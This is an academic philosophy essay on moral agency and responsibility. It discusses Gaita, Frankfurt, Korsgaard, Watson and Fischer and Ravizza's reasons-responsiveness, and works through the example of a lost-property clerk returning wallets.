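The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita holds that moral problems are problems for particular people. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on him to argue that nobody could build a moral machine, and illustrates the point with three men who need advice. Two of them, Brian and Charles, sensibly rely on others. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles has his car repaired as a mechanic suggests, without further thought. Any consideration that counts for whoever does the calculation or diagnoses the fault also counts for Brian or Charles, so in principle it does not matter who does the thinking.

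Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma. With treatment, his father will probably live another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. Adam follows the advice of an app and sleeps easily. Sparrow thinks that Adam's thinking is shallow where it needs to be deep, a criticism that would make no sense if applied to Brian or Charles. If the mortgage advice turns out to be wrong, Brian can tell himself that he chose reasonably on the information he had. If Adam comes to believe that he made the wrong choice, he can't console himself this way, and his remorse will be about his own decision rather than the advice.

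Adam may still ask for advice. He can ask the doctors what sort of life his father would have, or talk to someone who has faced the same choice. Sparrow says that asking can show that a person takes a decision seriously, but whether Adam could accept a moral verdict purely on someone else's word is a separate question.

Remorse is central to Gaita's ethics. *Evil* (2023), a commentary on his book *Good and Evil*, quotes his remark that remorse "teaches us what it is to wrong another". In Levy's account, which draws on Gaita, remorse isolates people. A remorseful man may know that others could have done what he did, but he is the one who did it. He must also understand whom he has harmed. Von der Ruhr (1997) explains that for Gaita this means recognising the victim as a unique and irreplaceable individual, and that Gaita thinks Kant's theory leaves no room for this. So remorse involves the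 individuality of both the wrongdoer and the victim.

Pihlström (2011), in *Guilt*, calls the risk of making morality too private "ethical solipsism", the idea that guilt can ultimately concern only me in any morally deep way. He wants to avoid this while keeping what is true in it. Gaita does not mean that morality is private opinion either. *Gaita (5)* quotes him as saying that the sincere personal opinions of Socrates' partners in conversation were worthless unless they came from disciplined thought and character.

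Gaita's account of remorse does not require Winch's conclusion that the right answer may differ between two people in the same situation. For remorse to isolate someone, it is enough that nobody else can have done the deed for him. Two sons in Adam's position might each have to make up his own mind, and both might be right to continue the treatment. Universalizability could hold for them without making either decision less personal.

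Brian's case is also closer to Adam's than it first seems. If Brian gets his sums wrong and his children lose their home, his remorse will be as much his own as Adam's is. Sparrow allows for this, saying that practical decisions also have a moral aspect and that responsibility for them is personal even when anyone could have done the calculation.

### Routine honesty

As Vaughan says, Winch exempts only a certain class of first-person judgements, such as Vere's, from universalizability. Levy points out that the principle could still hold within military justice alone, or within natural justice alone. When the lost-property clerk returns a wallet to the woman who dropped it, no moral demands conflict. Suppose a colleague of the clerk's thought long and hard and announced that keeping the banknotes was the right thing for her to do. We might agree that she had learned something about herself,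 but not that she was right to keep the money.

If the clerk caught his own brother stealing from the wallets, he would face a decision more like the ones Winch had in mind, and would be in much the same position as Levy's son. But his ordinary honesty would be no less his own, just as Vere was already a moral agent before he had to judge Billy.

Gaita's view applies more widely. In a 2025 essay in *Australian Book Review*, he writes that "nearly all moral thinking" is personal, and his remarks on remorse certainly fit the clerk. A colleague could have served the traveller instead. But if the clerk carelessly hands her wallet to a thief, the colleague cannot feel remorse in his place, and the clerk will not get rid of it by pointing out that everyone in the office is equally careless. He can be irreplaceable in this way without doing anything unusual.

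Winch's discussion of the Good Samaritan also suggests that a decision can be someone's own and still be the one everybody should have made. In the parable, a priest and a Levite walk past a man whom robbers have left injured by the road, and then a Samaritan stops to help. As Hertzberg explains, Winch thinks the Samaritan saw that there was something he had to do. The other two did not see this, though they might well have agreed on a questionnaire that one should always help people in distress. Nobody else could see it for the Samaritan, but few of us would say that walking past was right for the priest.

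Even Vere follows a shared standard, since he hangs Billy because the naval code demands it. A less thoughtful captain might have quickly reached the same verdict by looking up the penalty. If Winch is right that the decision was Vere's own, conforming to the code did not make it less his.

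## Reflection as a condition of moral agency

The lost-property clerk has never agonised over what to do with a wallet, as Captain Vere agonised before hanging Billy Budd. Some philosophers would find this more troubling than the clerk's resemblance to his colleagues. They think a person's conduct is her own because she can endorse or reject her impulses, which most or all other animals cannot do. Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard developed the two best-known accounts of this kind.

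### Frankfurt on the wanton

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Frankfurt (1971) asks what distinguishes persons from other creatures with minds. Animals want things, and some may even deliberate about how to get them, but they do not seem to have views about their own wants. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something, such as a desire to eat. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a certain desire, as when someone wishes she wanted to exercise.

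Frankfurt is mainly interested in one kind of second-order desire, the *second-order volition*, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire should move one to act. He contrasts this with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but does not want the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt calls a creature without any second-order volitions a "wanton" and does not count wantons as persons.

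He illustrates the difference with two addicts who both give in to the drug every time. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win, so when he gives in he can say that something other than himself made him do it. The other addict is a wanton. He may have the same two desires, and he may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire wins.

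Frankfurt thinks all very young children are wantons. He allows that some adults may be wantons too, and that adults may sometimes act wantonly. Suppose the clerk is tempted by a wallet full of cash. He has a second-order volition if he cares whether the temptation or his usual honesty wins, and he is a wanton in this respect if he doesn't. We can't tell which he is from the fact that he has never thought the matter through, because Frankfurt says that people can satisfy their second-order volitions without any forethought. Some people want to be kind and are moved by kindness without thinking about it, and the clerk may be honest in the same way.

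This would make him a person in Frankfurt's sense, but it would not show that he acts for moral reasons. Second-order volitions need not express any moral evaluation, and people can form them capriciously. A thief might be delighted to be moved by greed. We would probably hold him accountable for his thefts, and more readily than we would a kleptomaniac who hates stealing. The account therefore fits the stronger sense of moral agency better than the weaker one.

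### Korsgaard on stepping back

Korsgaard's account, in *The Sources of Normativity*, is closer to morality. It begins with someone who has a strong impulse to do something and wonders whether to do it. She goes through roughly these steps:

1. An impulse arises, for example a desire to keep some money.
2. She steps back and notices it as an impulse, so that it no longer simply carries her along.
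3. She asks whether the desire is really a reason to act.
4. She considers the act together with its purpose, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls a maxim, and asks whether someone with her identity could will this maxim as a law.
5. If she could, she has a reason to act. If she could not, she has an obligation not to.

The identity in the fourth step is a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her actions worth doing. Most people have several. A woman may think of herself as a mother, a Catholic and someone's friend, and each identity gives her reasons and obligations.

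Korsgaard compares three maxims, using an example from Plato. I may keep my own weapon because I want it. I may not refuse to return yours because I want it, but I may refuse because you have gone mad and might hurt someone. The first two maxims have the same purpose and the last two have the same act, so whether a maxim is good depends on how its act and purpose fit together.

If the clerk were tempted by the cash, he could test the maxim "I will keep her money because I want it." He would presumably reject it as something a clerk does not do. Korsgaard points out that we often leave out "ought" when we speak of social roles, as when someone says that a psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients. The clerk's "that's how we do it" might also leave out an "ought," or it might mean only that he has never done anything else.

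A role can also support bad conduct. Korsgaard discusses a knight who believes he will be dishonoured unless he duels a man who insulted him, and he may be right about what the duel means for his standing. She argues that reflection should not stop at the role. Someone who asks why it matters to be a knight, or a clerk, will find that they need some practical identity to have reasons at all, and that they need one because they are a reflective human being. They must therefore value their own humanity, and Korsgaard argues that they must value other people's too, since reasons are not private. This last part of the argument is controversial. G. A. Cohen, in his reply to the lectures, objected that a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour seems to have obligations in just the way Korsgaard describes.

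Unlike Frankfurt, Korsgaard thinks a human adult may behave like a wanton but cannot be one, because anyone who acts on the desire of the moment treats that desire as a reason, and this commitment is itself a second-order volition. On her view, the clerk has already taken a stand on his conduct by acting.

### How much reflection an agent needs

So far "reflection" could mean something the clerk does at the counter, something he did years ago, or something he is merely able to do. The requirement can therefore take three forms:

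- *Reflection before each act*: someone exercises moral agency only if she has just stepped back and asked whether to do what she is doing.
- *Past endorsement*: she must have considered this way of acting at some time and approved of it.
- *Standing capacity*: she must be able to step back and question what she is doing when something goes wrong.

Korsgaard's lectures support more than one view of the reflection that moral agency requires. She says that actual moral agents apply the test of reflective endorsement to all their particular motives, which sounds like reflection before each act. But she also says she calls the human mind reflective because its structure makes thoughtfulness possible, not because people are thoughtful, and that sounds like a standing capacity.

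The original clerk is not a moral agent if agency requires either reflection before each act or past endorsement, but he probably is if it requires only a standing capacity to reflect. Suppose a traveller tells him that a gang has been watching people drop wallets and then describing the wallets at his counter. If he can ask himself whether a description is still enough to hand over a wallet, he has the capacity, even though he has never used it at work.

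By comparison, Walter thought about the procedure carefully in his first year, approved of it, and has since become completely rigid. When told about the gang, he can only repeat that the description was correct.

| | Reflection before each act | Past endorsement | Standing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clerk | fails | fails | probably passes |
| Ruth, who thinks over every claim | passes | passes | passes |
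| Walter, who approved years ago and cannot reconsider | fails | passes | fails |
| Rowlands's rescuer, who jumps into a pond to save a child | fails | may fail | passes |

It is hard to believe that agency requires reflection before each act, since hardly anyone would deny that the rescuer at the pond was exercising moral agency. Walter's case is a problem for the view that past endorsement makes someone an agent. We could blame him for letting himself become so rigid, but it seems odd that one good morning's thinking should make him more of an agent today than the clerk, who can still change his mind.

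August Gorman proposes a more lenient form of endorsement in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*. Gorman argues that an action can be attributable to someone who has never considered her motive, as long as the process that led to the action disposes her to approve of the motive at least minimally if she were to reflect on it. The clerk would probably meet this condition. If asked whether he minds being someone who returns wallets because that is the practice, he might well say that it's a decent enough practice.

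### The regress of endorsements

If a desire needs the support of a higher desire, the higher one may need support too. In "Free Agency", Gary Watson (1975) asks whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. These volitions are also desires, so adding one to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to win, but he might not care whether that second-order desire wins. If a third-order desire must settle the matter, the same question arises about it.

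Frankfurt had anticipated part of this objection. He says a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, and someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can reply that the question does not arise. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it merely means refusing to consider still higher-order desires. He adds that if the decisive commitment is what ends the series, it could just as well be a commitment to a course of action, in which case higher-order desires are no longer fundamental.

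Frankfurt later suggested, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), that the series ends when a person is satisfied with her desires, in that she has no interest in changing them. This is ingenious because a lack of interest in change is not another desire and so needs no support. The clerk has no interest in changing his desires either. But Frankfurt adds that satisfaction must come from some appreciation of one's own condition. It is doubtful that the clerk has this, and if he must look into himself to get it, we have to ask again how much he must reflect.

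Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. When deciding what to do, she usually asks which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of her desires she wants to act on.

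Watson also notes that culture can produce desires that do not express a person's values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it even when she sees no justification for staying married. The clerk's honesty might be like this. If the office closed and he found a wallet in the street, he might feel uneasy about keeping it yet see no reason to return it. But if he said straight away that the owner would be worried, his honesty would express a value, even if he had never put it into words. Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have an articulate conception of the good, but he thinks we all have aims and principles that we are willing to defend.

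Watson's objection is about what makes a desire one's own. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder raise a different regress in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012). They start from the claim that deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons. Ruth thinks over each claim to a wallet because the claimant might be a thief. If she could act for a reason only after deliberating, she would first have had to deliberate about whether to think the claim over, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and so on without end. So she must have responded to some reason without deliberating. And if she can start thinking for a reason without prior deliberation, it is hard to see why the clerk could not hand over a wallet in the same way.

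Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation is a valuable tool that relies on more basic capacities to think and act for reasons. They do not think deliberation is what makes an action count as done for a reason.

Korsgaard might answer that reflection, on her view, is not always a separate mental act. Someone who acts on a desire thereby treats it as a reason, and does not need to stop and consider it first. This avoids the regress, but it also means that the clerk endorses what he does merely by doing it deliberately, so he can no longer fail to be a moral agent for lack of reflection.

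Arpaly and Schroeder extend their argument to merely possible deliberation, denying that an action is done for a reason *in virtue of* some deliberation the agent could have carried out. A series of possible deliberations would take Ruth no time, but she could do each one for a reason only in virtue of another. I think a standing capacity to reflect can still be required for accountability, as long as it is not meant to explain what acting for a reason is.

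### Whether reflection improves what people do

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith questions one reason for valuing reflection, namely that it catches mistakes. He doubts that it does so nearly as well as philosophers suppose. If our first thoughts are unreliable enough to need checking, the thoughts we use to check them may be unreliable too. He also draws on psychological research about how badly people understand their own minds.

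Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to compare four pairs of nylon stockings and say which was best. The pairs were identical, but nearly four times as many people chose the one on the far right as the one on the far left. When asked why, people mentioned things like the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Reflection may make people like this more confident without making them more accurate.

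Reflection can even make an honest person worse. Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will, leaving everything to a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She disapproves of suppressing wills, but she has read Hume and thinks she disapproves only because such acts *usually* do harm. Suppressing this one would do good, so she sees no reason to obey the feeling, whereas a less thoughtful lawyer would have produced the will.

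Korsgaard's remedy is more reflection. The lawyer should ask why usefulness should move her any more than disapproval did, and eventually whether she could will her maxim as a law. This might bring her back to honesty, but clever people often stop reflecting when they reach the answer they wanted.

Kornblith's evidence counts strongly against the view that reflecting before every act is bound to make an agent act better, but less against the standing capacity to reflect. The shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, whereas a clerk who hears about the gang needs to think about thieves and descriptions, not the hidden causes of his behaviour. He can also ask a colleague, who may notice what he has missed. The capacity need not be very reliable to be worth having, since without it he could correct himself only by luck or training.

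### Acting well without watching oneself

David Velleman, in "The Way of the Wanton" (2008), thinks that reflection can detach people from what they are doing. A thirsty person looks for water and imagines how it would taste. If she starts to think about her thirst, she is no longer looking for water, and she may have to tell herself to stop thinking about it and get a drink. Velleman reads Frankfurt's second-order volitions as a way of reconnecting with motives from which reflection has distanced us. But a person can also overcome this distance by becoming so absorbed in an activity that she stops reflecting.

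Velleman finds this ideal in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text in which a craftsman, Woodworker Qing, forgets about praise, rewards and even his own body before he begins to carve. Velleman compares such stories with what the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called "flow", in which people doing something difficult and well within their skill stop interrupting themselves with doubts. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unskilled Zhuangzi* that the oldest part of the text criticises this sort of skill at least as often as it celebrates it. Even if Velleman is wrong about the text, he could still be right that people often act at their best without watching themselves.

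This gives the clerk only limited help, because flow requires a challenge and he may not be paying attention to his work. The craftsmen are also less oblivious than they first appear. Cook Ding, the most famous of them, carves oxen with ease, but when he comes to a complicated joint he warns himself to be careful and works very slowly. *Flow and Wonder in the Zhuangist Ideal of Wandering* makes a similar point about the text's ideal in general, arguing that flow cannot continue without interruption and that people need detached reflection when a challenge breaks it. An agent can therefore spend most of her time in Velleman's higher kind of wantonness and still keep the capacity to stop and think.

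### Animals that help without reflecting

Animals are a harder test because some seem to act out of concern but may be unable to reflect at all. In an experiment that Jules Masserman and colleagues published in 1964, rhesus monkeys pulled chains to get food. The researchers then set one chain to also give another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys came to avoid that chain, and one stopped pulling either chain for twelve days after seeing the other monkey's distress.

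Rowlands would say that a monkey acts for a moral reason if it is moved by concern for another monkey. He rejects the usual argument that such concern isn't moral because the animal cannot scrutinise its motives and so has no control over them. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he calls the belief that scrutiny provides this control the "miracle-of-the-meta". If a first-order motive can move a creature without its control, a thought about that motive presumably can too. This is close to Watson's objection to Frankfurt. Rowlands thinks a creature can act for moral reasons as long as its emotions reliably respond to what is good or bad in a situation, such as another creature's suffering.

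Korsgaard denies that unreflective conformity is moral agency. She says that an animal's attention is fixed on the world and that "its desires are its will". In a later essay replying to the primatologist Frans de Waal, she argues that the morality of conduct depends on the agent's capacity to govern herself by asking whether she ought to act on an intention, rather than on how kind the intention is. A monkey that spares its companion may be gentle, but it has not judged that it ought to do so.

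Both philosophers deny that the monkey is accountable, so they disagree only about the weaker of the two senses of moral agency. The case of the rescuer at the pond makes me doubt Korsgaard's position on that weaker sense.

Someone who helps a drowning child without stopping to reflect acts out of concern for the child, and it would be strange if that concern were a moral reason only because she could have reflected. A defender of Korsgaard could reply that the ability to reflect changes how she sees the child. Just as someone who knows a language can hardly hear its words as mere noise, perhaps a reflective creature cannot help seeing a drowning child as a reason to act. This may be true of human beings, but it does not show that a creature moved by sympathy alone has no moral reason.

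Accountability is different because it involves demands for justification. We cannot ask the monkey why it pulled the chain, or expect it to reconsider in light of what we say. Young children are somewhere in between. Strawson says that parents cannot treat a small child simply as a responsible person or simply as something to manage, and that they gradually move from the second attitude towards the first. They ask "How would you like it if she did that to you?" before the child can give much of an answer, and being asked is partly how the child learns to answer.

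### The requirement that survives

Acting for moral reasons probably does not require reflection, but accountability requires the capacity for it. An accountable agent must be able to question what she is doing when she has cause to, and to act on her answer. She can ask whether a procedure is fair to the people in the queue without examining her own desires, and she need not have questioned the practice before. The clerk meets the requirement if a traveller's complaint could make him think again about descriptions, and if he would then change what he does or take the matter to his manager.

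The capacity to reflect is of little use, though, to someone who never notices that anything is wrong. Suppose three men come to the counter in one week and describe three different wallets in exactly the same words. The clerk can't decide to reflect on this until it strikes him as odd. If noticing the oddity also took reflection, he would have to reflect on every claim, so something less deliberate has to alert him.

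## Predictability and responsiveness to reasons

Many philosophers consider responsiveness to reasons more basic to responsibility than reflection is. Noticing that three descriptions are oddly alike is part of that responsiveness. The clerk might seem to have very little of it, since he is about as predictable as a ticket machine.

We can predict that an honest friend will return a wallet because we know she responds to reasons. Unpredictability isn't a sign of agency either, since a roulette ball is unpredictable and is not an agent.

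An argument from predictability needs a further step. Someone making it might claim that predictable people cannot act otherwise, and then appeal to the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out several arguments for this principle. We excuse people when brainwashing or a severe compulsion left them no choice, and it seems unfair to blame anyone for something unavoidable. An opponent can reply that brainwashed and compelled people also lack other things, such as a normal ability to weigh reasons, and that this may be why we excuse them.

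### Luther's refusal

In 1521 Martin Luther refused to take back his writings. According to tradition, he said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Daniel Dennett discusses the case in *Elbow Room* (1984). If Luther's conscience did make it impossible for him to recant, his friends could have predicted his refusal with complete confidence. Yet he was taking full responsibility for it, and it would be odd for an admirer or an enemy to think that his words excused him. Dennett says that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person by offering him a thousand dollars, and this hardly makes his refusal less his own. Nobody else controls such people. *Alternative Possibilities, Volitional Necessities, and Character Setting* explains that they can do only one thing because every other course is unthinkable to them.

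One could doubt that Luther was strictly unable to recant, since he could have said the words "I recant". But he could not have said them while his character stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man hands his wallet to a mugger. The man could have refused, in the sense that he controlled his arm and knew how to keep the wallet. But if we hold fixed that he is rational and values his life far more than his money, he had no other option.

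Incompatibilists reply differently. They think nobody is responsible if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything anyone does. Robert Kane, for example, holds that Luther could be responsible for his refusal even if he could not have recanted that day, provided he had formed his conscience through earlier choices that were open when he made them. On this view, an inevitable act can be fully the agent's own, but only if she had alternatives earlier.

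In *When the Will is Free*, Fischer and Ravizza discuss incompatibilists who accept that people can rarely do otherwise. If responsibility requires alternatives and alternatives are rare, we might be responsible for very little. Tracing responsibility back to earlier choices avoids this only if people made enough open choices of the right kind. The lost-property clerk learned his job by watching his colleagues, and he may never have chosen to become someone who returns wallets. Many honest people were brought up to be honest, and it would be strange to give them less credit than someone who once nearly became a thief.

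If determinism is true, it is true of everyone, so it is not a special problem for predictable people. Maud's whims, such as asking a claimant to sing, are hard to predict, but the past and the laws of nature would still fix them as firmly as they fix the clerk's routine.

### Jones and Black

Luther's own character ruled out the alternatives. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, constructs cases in which something else rules them out without influencing what the person does. In Frankfurt's first example, Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he is hardly responsible for the act. But if he acts only on his original reasons, he seems as responsible as he would have been without the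 threat, even if the threat would have moved him had he not already decided.

A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers to keep his own involvement hidden. He watches Jones and will intervene, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain, only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

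Black's plan works only if he can predict Jones. Frankfurt suggests that Jones might have faced the same choice many times, and that his face always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. So Jones is predictable, at least a moment in advance, as well as unable to do otherwise, and neither fact seems to excuse him.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some prior sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he had a small alternative after all. But if the sign is an involuntary twitch, it is hard to see how the ability to give a different one could make anyone responsible for a murder.

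Kane and David Widerker have a stronger objection. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes a kind of determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones may still decide otherwise once Black has chosen not to intervene. Frankfurt points out that earlier events need not have made the sign inevitable, but an incompatibilist can answer that Jones's freedom then lies in whatever happened before the sign. Even a compatibilist may be unconvinced. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, maintains that stories like Frankfurt's should not change our minds about the principle.

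Refuting the principle would not settle the wider dispute about determinism. In his article *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer argues that an incompatibilist could agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise and still think that determinism rules responsibility out.

For the clerk's case, we need only Frankfurt's more modest point that whether we excuse someone should depend on what led him to act. Black's readiness to intervene did not lead Jones to act, and a traveller's correct prediction of the clerk's next move does not lead the clerk to make it.

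### Whether praise requires an alternative

Another argument for the principle starts from the idea that "ought" implies "can". If we blame Kristin for robbing a bank, we think she ought not to have robbed it, and so she must have been able to refrain. But the same reasoning gives a different result for praise. If we praise someone for returning a wallet because she ought to have returned it, it follows only that she could have returned it, not that she could have kept it.

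Susan Wolf (1980) argues in *Asymmetrical freedom* that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if she was bound to do it, whereas someone who does wrong is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. People say "He couldn't hurt a fly" as a compliment, without implying that he deserves no credit for his gentleness. *Freedom and Reason* reports that Wolf asks why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than goodness and truth. A mother who is unable to be cruel to her children, for example, has no reason to regret lacking that ability.

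Other philosophers defend versions of this view. *Alternatives and responsibility* uses examples like Luther's to show that praise does not require alternatives, and says we should first ask whether the agent *should* have done otherwise. Mayr (2019) argues for a restricted version in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, on which responsibility for praiseworthy actions cannot generally presuppose that the agent could have acted otherwise.

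On Wolf's view, someone whose circumstances growing up left her unable to help being kind can be praised, while someone whose circumstances left him unable to help being cruel escapes blame. This asymmetry makes better sense, and may seem less like favouritism, if responsibility depends on being able to do the right thing for the right reasons. The kind person has shown that she can do this by doing it. The cruel person lacked that ability if he really could not have acted well.

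This helps the clerk only if he acts for good reasons. If the reason he could not bring himself to keep a stranger's wallet is that it is hers, being bound to return it does not diminish his agency. But he might instead be bound to hand over *any* wallet to *anyone* who described it. Luther's "could not" was not like that, because he said in the same speech that he would not recant unless Scripture or plain reason convinced him. He might have been wholly predictable to someone who knew what he had read, and still have changed his mind if he had read something else.

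### Mechanisms that respond to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza made this kind of flexibility central to responsibility in a 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. They call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". In the book's third chapter, *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, they say that someone has this control, roughly, when her action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. They look at the mechanism and not the whole person because of examples like Frankfurt's. Jones could not have acted differently, since Black would have stopped him, but the process by which Jones actually decided could have produced a different decision if his reasons had been different. Black's brain manipulation would have been a different process.

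*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why Fischer and Ravizza rejected two simple answers to how responsive the mechanism must be. One is that it must be *strongly* responsive, meaning that whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. This requirement is too strict, because a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong, and whose desire to steal is not overwhelming, is surely responsible for the theft even though he failed to act on a sufficient reason not to steal.

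A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it would lead the agent to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a shoplifter could resist his desire to steal only if a teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door, which he would treat as a reason not to steal. He meets the condition, but few of us would call him responsible on that basis.

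Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to separate recognising reasons, which they call *receptivity*, from acting on them, which they call *reactivity*. Their *moderate* standard is strict about receptivity. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern that has some basis in reality. We can test this by imagining an interview with him about real and hypothetical cases. A clerk would fail if he would refuse a wallet to a man who had slapped its owner but saw no reason to refuse it to a man who had stabbed her. The standard for reactivity is much lower. The mechanism need only lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza think this is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can act on one such reason can act on any.

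In Fischer and Ravizza's account, the mechanism must also be the agent's own. People make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, usually as they grow up. A child comes to see that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Derk Pereboom describes a case in which manipulators directly control what a man called Plum thinks. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer can say that Plum is not responsible because the mechanism is not his own. But Fischer thinks Plum may be responsible if the manipulators only shaped him at the start of his life.

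Ownership is a weaker requirement than authorship. The clerk can meet it without ever having judged the procedure for himself or endorsed his motives. He may only need to accept that a traveller can fairly complain about *him* if he gives her wallet to the wrong person.

### Three clerks and a thousand claims

An invented example shows why predictability is weak evidence of whether someone responds to reasons. Three clerks, A, B and C, each handle 1,000 claims for lost wallets in which the claimant describes the wallet correctly. There is no reason to refuse 990 of the claims, but there is a moral reason to refuse each of the other 10, and the clerk has seen or heard enough to notice it. For instance, one claimant is stalking the wallet's owner. He can describe her wallet because he used to live with her, and he asks whether her new address is in it.

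All three clerks hand over the wallet in the 990 ordinary cases. Of the 10 dangerous claims, A refuses 8, B refuses none, and C refuses only the 3 made while a supervisor is watching.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B | Clerk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often "he will hand it over" is right | 99.2% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Dangerous claims refused | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Refused with a supervisor watching | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
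| Refused with nobody watching | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

An observer who always predicts "he will hand it over" is right about each clerk at least 99.2% of the time. This accuracy differs by less than one percentage point across the three clerks, while their rates of refusing dangerous claims range from 0% to 80%. A seems slightly less predictable than the other two only to people who do not know his reasons. Someone who can tell which claims are dangerous, and predicts that A will refuse exactly those, is right 99.8% of the time.

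Checking a sample of claims may not help either. Suppose ten of a clerk's 1,000 claims are dangerous and the office audits 50 claims at random. The audit has a 95% chance of missing any given dangerous claim, and about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. More often than not, then, the auditor will see 50 correct decisions whichever clerk she is checking. She would need to audit about 260 claims to have a 95% chance of finding even one dangerous one. She would do better to look for the dangerous claims directly, but she should not stand behind the clerk while he handles them, because C would look better than A when watched.

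Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities, and B might lack any of them. He may fail to notice that the claimant is dangerous, notice it without seeing it as a reason to refuse, or see the reason but be unable to change what he does. His record is the same in each case. If, in Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview, he answered every question about stalkers with "But the description fits," he would lack receptivity, at least to reasons of this kind. If instead he said straight away that such a man should not get the wallet, but that it was not a clerk's job to interfere, we could reasonably hold him accountable for handing it over.

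A's two mistakes are less troubling. In *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, Schlosser suggests that we can judge whether someone was responsive to a reason he did not respond to by looking at similar situations in which the reason was more obvious. If A refuses whenever the danger is plain, and missed two cases where the signs were faint, he was probably responsive to the danger all along. If he consistently failed to respond, however obvious the reason and however high the stakes, that would be evidence that he was not.

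Schlosser applies this to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. On an experimenter's orders, 26 of 40 participants gave a person in the next room what they believed were the most severe electric shocks available. Schlosser argues that these participants were still responsive to moral reasons. Many were visibly distressed, and most people refused in other versions of the experiment where they had to inflict the pain directly and could see the suffering. This is reasonable evidence about people in general but weaker evidence about any particular participant, since someone who obeyed in one version might also have obeyed in another.

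### Where the account strains

Whether a clerk has guidance control can depend on how we describe the mechanism behind his actions, and Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no general rule for when two processes count as the same mechanism. Suppose our original clerk hands over wallets from habit, but starts to think when a claimant asks about an address. If habit and thinking are separate mechanisms, the habit stopped operating without ever responding to the danger, and he might not have guidance control over any of his routine returns. If the mechanism includes whatever interrupts the habit when something is wrong, he has guidance control over all of them. The second description seems better because an experienced clerk does not stop paying attention between difficult claims, though experiments would have to show how readily real habits give way to new reasons.

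But we cannot define the mechanism as broadly as we like. If it were the clerk's whole brain, it would count as responsive to reasons even when a hypnotist had made him hand over the wallet, because his brain responds to reasons the rest of the time.

The claim that someone who can react to one reason can react to any is also doubtful. Alfred Mele imagines an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for years, even for his daughter's wedding next door, but who would run outside if the house caught fire. His ability to react to that one very strong reason does not show that he was able to attend the wedding. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from psychopathy, arguing that receptivity and reactivity each depend on at least two separate systems. If so, a person might be able to act on one kind of reason but not another.

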